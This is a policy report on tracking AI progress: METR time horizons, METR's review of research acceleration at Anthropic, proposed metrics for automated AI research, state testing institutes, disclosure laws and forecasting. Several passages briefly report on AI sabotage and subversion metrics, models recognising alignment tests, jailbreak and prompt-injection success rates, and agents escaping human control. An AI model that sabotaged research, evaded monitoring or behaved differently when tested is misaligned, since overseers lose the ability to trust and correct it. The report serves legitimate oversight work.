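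Horizon estimates for individual models call for more caution. Officials should ask which task suite an estimate comes from, what success rate it refers to and how wide its interval is. An estimate of 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66 hours does not show that a model is better than one estimated at 10 hours or worse than one estimated at 15. METR also doesn't measure every model. Its chart still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 after an update in May 2026, so the model with the longest horizon on the chart may not be the most capable one available.

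How useful a time horizon is for a policy decision depends on how closely the work at issue resembles METR's tasks. Cyberattacks are a good match because the suite includes security tasks, a computer can check whether an attack worked, and an attacker can tolerate failed attempts. Routine programming is a weaker match because a real project also needs code that colleagues can read and maintain. A time horizon in software gives almost no information about what AI can do in teaching, social work or legislative drafting, and none about how many jobs in those fields will disappear.

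For work like this, a department can use the same method instead of relying on the published number. It could pick 50 ordinary cases, record how long its staff take, have a model do the same cases, and ask experienced colleagues to grade both sets without knowing which is which. If the model's work were acceptable half the time, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to rank two similar models, but it would reliably distinguish a tool that handles a quarter of the cases from one that handles three-quarters. If the department kept the cases private and ran the same test on each new model, it could also estimate the growth rate for its own work.

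## What companies know and what governments can obtain

Public benchmark scores and time horizons mostly describe models that outsiders can use. Developers also have models that only their staff can use, and they use these to help build the next ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Outside evaluators know them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. A government that follows public scores learns about such a model when it goes on sale, possibly months after the company began using it for research.

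This blind spot matters most for AI research acceleration, the speed-up of AI progress from using AI to do AI research. If better models help produce better ones, forecasts based on past growth will underestimate the pace of progress. A few companies hold most of the evidence on whether this is happening, and in 2026 one of them let outsiders look at its evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

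METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The data included:

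- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- training compute, and past gains in the efficiency of algorithms
- headcount, and which staff were behind which advances
- lines of code written and money spent on running AI agents
- staff surveys on how much AI helped each team
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

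METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A capability that would have taken 18 months at the old rate would take about 14 months at 1.3 times that rate, nine months at twice the rate and six months at three times the rate. Even at the slowest of these speeds, the hospitals and water companies in the earlier example would lose four months.

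The best-documented evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied the method of analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

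#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it stresses that this number is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, an overall doubling means AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. At the ends of METR's range, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 or 2.6 times the old rate.

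Some of the evidence for AI's role is public. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the acceleration began around the time Anthropic's Claude models could first write code on their own for hours. She also cites Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, with people supervising, up from almost none early in the year. Staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant.

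Staff also gave much larger estimates in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. Even an accurate estimate would not mean that progress sped up by the same factor. If AI makes 55% of the work in a project 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, so it is only about twice as fast.

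Better survey questions can remove part of the problem. In a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much faster people finish tasks) and value (how much more useful their work is to their team). Someone who uses AI to make ten charts that nobody needs gains speed but adds little value. Measures of code output need similar care. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note listed in METR's *Notas de investigación*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is about a quarter of the increase in code, and it describes individual productivity rather than the company's overall progress.

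#### Other explanations

METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or because causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR thought. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR found no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the result.

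The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. That may be right, but outsiders cannot use unpublished evidence to settle the question.

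nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, raises what is probably the most useful objection for a forecaster. On the public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company's progress doubled twice. Anthropic may therefore have benefited late from the same training method, in which case AI's help with research explains less of the change. A comparison with rivals lends this some support, since METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR's two explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic was catching up and that it tunes its models less to benchmarks.

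Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. By contrast, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it against public data, but he ended up convinced.

The next year of data should help distinguish these explanations. A late gain from one training method would change the speed of Anthropic's progress once, and the rate would then stay steady. If AI's help with research is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, and other developers that use their own models heavily should see a similar change. A government can watch for these signs on the public index, with a delay of a few months.

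### What outsiders can check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

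| Finding | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models improved faster from late 2025 | The same change shows up in public index scores |
| Progress was 1.9 times as fast, counting unreleased models | The result and its interval are public, but nobody outside can run the models |
| Growth in training compute was not the cause | The data are confidential, and outside estimates of compute are rough |
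| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | Most of the reasoning is redacted |
| No bottleneck is likely to stop progress within 12 months | The analysis is redacted |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but a much weaker one to withhold the evidence from a government body that can keep it confidential. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the evidence.

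A second METR finding shows why a government might want the confidential version. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

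The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a factor of two has consequences under Anthropic's own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic then stated in a November filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold,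 based on its current rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

So Anthropic set the threshold, took the measurement and decided how to describe the result. An outside review changed the public's understanding within three months, but it took place because Anthropic invited it. In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

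#### Other ways of opening the books

Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would operate outside human control. Apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Questions about risk may be easier to answer in public than questions about what makes research faster, because competitors could profit from the answers to the latter.

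Auditors can also examine data without taking it away. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses an audit of Google DeepMind by AVERI, which audits AI companies. Writing for AVERI, Carly Tryens describes a secure enclave, a closed computing environment, as a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing. She wants policymakers to require this kind of deep access. AVERI took no payment for the audit and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though like METR it accepts free use of their models. Miles Brundage, who speaks for AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits on a larger scale.

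OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, gives figures over time. In March, the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, half the October rate, and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, just over a third of the October rate. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

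These figures come closer than METR's report to something a ministry could follow over time, but they mostly describe what goes into research. In a July note, METR (2026) explains why that makes it hard to estimate acceleration. Knowing that staff use AI a lot is not enough to estimate how much it speeds up progress, and measures of progress itself combine AI's contribution with the effects of compute, staff and new ideas. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own metrics and does not expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as they do. It also wants governments to require every frontier developer to track and publish such indicators, which would at least mean that companies could no longer choose whether to report.

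### Fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research

A government that wanted such a requirement would have to specify what to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics in March, eight months before METR's report. The metrics cover how far companies have automated research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people still understand and control the process. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

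| Metric | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Test results on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing an idea to test | Companies and outside testers |
| 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Trials in which all three do the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial |
| 3. Tests of oversight | Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring catches | Companies |
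| 4. Misalignment tests | How often models cheat, deceive or sabotage in test settings | Companies and outside testers |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Compute needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance | Companies, with rough outside estimates |
| 6. Staff views | Regular surveys on use and time saved, by task and team | Companies |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | A questionnaire at each major decision, such as launching a training run | Companies |
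| 8. Researchers' time | Software records of hours spent on each activity | Companies |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Errors found, their severity and the kind of review the work had | Companies |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Records of AI systems trying to undermine real research work | Companies |
| 11. Research headcount | Staff numbers and seniority by team, and the spread of performance | Companies, with partial data on sites such as LinkedIn |
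| 12. Use of compute | Compute spent on each research activity | Companies, with rough outside estimates |
| 13. Capital share | Spending on compute as a percentage of all research spending | Companies |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval | Companies |

The capital share is one of the simplest indicators to calculate. A company that spends $8 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it replaced half of its researchers with $1 billion of extra compute, the share would rise to 90%. But the share also rises when chips become more expensive or a company starts a bigger training run, so a rise does not necessarily mean that compute is replacing researchers.

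Headcount is harder to interpret. A fall in headcount could mean that AI is replacing researchers. But people may become more valuable just before full automation, because each can direct more AI systems. Headcount could then stay level or rise while AI takes over most of the work, and an official who waited for layoffs would notice this shift too late.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would be concerned if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work were also rising, though either change alone could be harmless. They also want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, since AI may speed up capabilities work more than safety work, where success is harder to measure.

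METR's access at Anthropic covered versions of several of these metrics, including research headcount, staff surveys, compute and algorithmic efficiency. The published summary of that data does not include defect counts, records of subversion incidents or measures of the time people spend checking AI's work. The best outside look so far therefore provides much more evidence on how fast research is going than on whether oversight is keeping up.

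Chan and colleagues suggest that companies begin with the metrics that take the least work, such as staff surveys and permission lists. Third parties could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources and build tools for tracking time. They recommend that governments use confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals published. The four metrics they consider most promising for such reporting are AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and the capital share.

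Industry totals would protect secrets, but only a handful of companies would report, and a total could hide the change a government wants to see. The pace of OpenAI's progress changed in 2024, and Anthropic's changed in 2025. If one of four equally sized companies doubled its rate of progress and the others stayed the same, the average rate would rise by only 25%. Officials would need each company's figures even if the public saw only the total.

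### Public bodies that test models

Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test frontier models. Most depend on the cooperation of developers.

| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Voluntary agreements, sometimes before release | Trend report, test results, research |
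| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements, and any open-weight model | Evaluations of individual models, technical guidance |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | Can demand documents and access | Guidelines, code of practice |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of research institutions | Depends on the member institution | Research and policy exchanges |
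| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Mainly cooperation with developers | Research and evaluation methods |
| Institutes in Japan and Singapore | Set up or designated by the government | Voluntary | Testing guides, joint tests |

#### United Kingdom

Britain's institute has come closest to producing a public series. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 10% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, and the length of cyber tasks they could complete doubled roughly every eight months. The institute also tested safeguards against biological misuse. Its experts needed ten minutes to get around the safeguards of one model, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

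The cyber figures are useful for policy because the institute gave the same kind of test to successive models, including some before their release. But the figures are incomplete because developers decide which models to submit and when. If a developer keeps its best model for internal research, as Anthropic did in 2026, the public trend will lag behind the real one unless the institute gets access to that model.

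Tests of whether models behave well are also difficult to interpret. In a November 2026 study in METR's research notes, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake. A decline in measured misbehaviour could therefore mean that models had become safer or that they had become better at recognising the test.

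#### United States

The US centre opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has no power to make a developer hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with it in 2024.

The centre does not need permission to test models that anyone can download. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. These differences are large, but they were measured at only one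 date. To show whether the gap is closing, the centre would have to repeat the same tests on each new generation of models and publish the results in the same form.

#### European Union

The EU AI Office is the exception on legal powers, since the Commission can require a developer to provide information and access to a model for testing. It can also bring in outside experts, and METR provides it with technical assistance. The Office is best known for publishing guidelines on who has to comply, a template for describing training data, and a code of practice on how developers can meet their duties. These documents help to standardise what companies record, which is necessary for tracking trends, but they contain no measurements. An EU scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to models that may pose a systemic risk.

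#### China and other Asian countries

China presents its AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as its counterpart to the institutes. Its member institutions do much of the testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a risk assessment of Chinese and foreign frontier models in July 2025. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and placed no model in red. Such zones are easy for officials to read but, like the OECD's five-level scales, can hide a lot of progress below the red line.

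China also has a compulsory source of data that Western countries lack. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which publishes the running total. The total grew from 302 services at the end of 2024 to 346 three months later. It does not measure the services' capabilities or include unreleased models.

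South Korea has gone further than its neighbours in putting safety duties into law. Its AI Basic Act gives its institute a legal foundation, and the Act's implementing rules set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for the safety duties of advanced systems. Japan's institute concentrates on guides to evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Singapore's institute, based at a university, has led joint testing with other countries.

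#### The international network

The institutes began working together formally in 2024 through a network whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

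Its most practical product is joint testing. In one exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The exercises mainly help the institutes learn why two teams can get different results from the same model. Each exercise has covered a different subject, so the results can't be used to track change over time. A small set of tests that every member ran on every major release would be more useful for monitoring, and would show when two countries' findings differed because of their methods.

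### Legal duties to disclose

Companies can end voluntary access whenever they decide it no longer benefits them. Legislators in Europe and several American states have therefore made some disclosure compulsory.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the government receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with further duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, technical documents on request, reports of serious incidents | Summary of training data, list of models with systemic risk |
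| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Regular summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Safety framework, a report with each new model, yearly incident summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework, annual reports by a new state office |

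#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing one. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

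Providers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Their technical documents must also state the compute used for training. This is better than outside estimates, especially because the total required by law includes compute used after pre-training to improve a model's abilities.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or restrict the model's sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

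The code of practice could turn some of this information into a time series. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and, with some exceptions, to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months. The reports are confidential and mostly in prose, so the Office would have to ask for the same measurements each time and compile them itself. Meta declined to sign the code, but the law still applies to the company.

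The Act's main gap for monitoring, which METR's assessment exposed, is that it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside many of the Act's duties, however much it speeds up that research.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, though they can propose another reasonable schedule. All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier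 model. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the billions these companies spend on compute.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the European one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but well below California's. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs take about 17 months to go from one threshold to the other. California therefore receives data on fewer models, but in the first years these are more likely to be at the frontier.

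New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and report every year. METR's guide for staff at frontier companies also covers Illinois's SB 315, which companies have to consider alongside the other two state laws and the European code.

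State laws are an unreliable source of data for a long time series. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a national standard. States may also define incidents or developers slightly differently, in which case officials could not simply add up their figures.

#### Which duties would reveal a trend

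These laws mostly produce one document per model or per incident. A report on a new model helps in judging that model, but it is hard to compare with other reports because companies choose their own tests and can change them between releases. Incident counts are more regular. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, though a rise could mean more incidents, wider use of AI or better reporting. Dividing the totals by a measure of AI use, such as the compute used to run models, would help separate these causes.

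None of the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires companies to publish how much AI is speeding up their research. California's summaries on internal use come closest, because they arrive regularly and cover unreleased models, but they only describe risks and the state keeps them confidential. If California also asked for the capital share, the use of compute and the number of subversion incidents, calculated the same way each quarter, it would have eight observations per company after two years. Officials could then notice a doubling in the rate of change without waiting for a company to invite someone in.

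## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and timeline models

Even complete data from AI companies would only describe what has already happened, so governments also need forecasts. Researchers produce these mainly by surveying AI researchers, questioning the same panel of experts repeatedly, running websites where anyone can forecast or bet, and building mathematical models of AI progress. The headline dates for very advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116, partly because the forecasts cover different things.

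### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series of expert surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest full results, from October 2023, are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences.

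The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date had been 2060.

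Another random group was asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the first group's date for tasks, even though jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. The second group may have answered differently because they first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

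The forecasts also depended on the format of the question. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among the half of respondents who named the year in which it would reach a given probability, and 34 years away among the half who gave probabilities for fixed years. The headline date of 2047 combines the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the result depends on how analysts fit and average the curves.

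Critics suspected that people worried about AI were more likely to take part in the survey. In *FAQ*, a reply to common criticisms, Grace reports a response rate of 15% and finds little sign of this bias. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar outcome (5%) as the whole group. Another bias probably made the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence too late, because people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected it sooner but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Grace still treats the forecasts as rough estimates. They also predate reasoning models, so they are better evidence of researchers' views in 2023 than of their views now.

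### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey planned to run for three years. One round, described in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

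In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

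The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. News reports can easily omit the condition attached to these dates. Without it, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance of AGI only around 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%).

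Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they have changed their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same panelists twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Between separate one-off surveys, a change like this could come from a different mix of respondents.

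LEAP has had its own wording problem. One question asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes. But someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even if they think rapid progress is impossible. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

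Questions in later rounds bear more directly on government decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Anyone can join Metaculus or Manifold, so neither has a fixed sample of forecasters. On Metaculus, people give probabilities, and the site scores them when the outcome is known. It also runs tournaments for AI systems and compares their forecasts with those of professional forecasters, which it hides so that the systems can't copy them. On Manifold, people trade with play money. If a contract that pays 100 units when an event happens costs 52, the market's probability for that event is 52%. A trader who believes the probability is 70% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

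Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was about the 2025 round of the leading mathematics competition for school pupils. The AI had to work within the same time limits as the human contestants, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month. At one point the price stood at 52%. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, covered any contest up to the end of 2025. Its price differed noticeably from those of similar markets, and users asked who would grade the answers and how the market would treat unclear computation times. Officials should therefore read a market's rules before quoting its price.

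Prediction market prices can change within minutes of a new result, but a survey goes out of date as soon as the news changes. For example, LEAP's panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3 hours and 24 minutes. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Timeline models

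A timeline model uses assumptions about compute, researchers and algorithms to forecast when AI will reach a milestone. The best known is the AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median forecast was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

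The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions:

- In December 2025 a new version of the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains.
- In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
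- In November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Eli Lifland's previous median had been around 2030.

The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to match top experts across virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

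#### A model simple enough to follow

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simplified version with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. This share depends on effective compute *E*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms:

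*f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(E / E₅₀)))*

*E₅₀* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People do only the remaining tasks, so automation multiplies their effective labour by 1 / (1 − *f*), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. But experiments also need compute, so over Kwa's range of assumptions a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. That output makes algorithms more efficient, which raises *E* and *f* further. A separate parameter accounts for each new improvement being harder to find.

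Going from 50% to 99% automation requires *E* to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/*v*). Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/*v* puts that factor between about 1,000 and 240 million. He assumes that in early 2026 compute grew 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so *E* grew 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, the move from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. The full model also includes the feedback from automation and a slowdown in compute growth after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

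Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the work. He doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. But the simple model still shows where better data would help most, because the date depends mainly on *v* and on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Repeated trials of how much AI speeds up researchers would help narrow down *v*.

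The larger model is very sensitive to its assumption about how quickly each further doubling of the time horizon becomes easier. According to METR, changing this assumption can move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added revenue and measured productivity gains as inputs, which should make the model less dependent on time horizons.

#### Objections to the November forecast

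Karthik Tadepalli, the economist whom METR's findings about Anthropic convinced, thinks forecasters have read too much into them. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that evidence about automating AI research is of little use for predicting the next step, from AI that is superhuman at research to AI that matches experts in every field. That step may depend on collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research does not automatically provide. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

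The blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but not its size, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The difference between 40% and 60% may not matter to a government that has to prepare for the possibility.

### How to grade a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

*Brier score = (probability − outcome)²*

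where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores 1. Averaging over many questions gives a forecaster's overall score.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

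| Forecast | Score if AI wins gold | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
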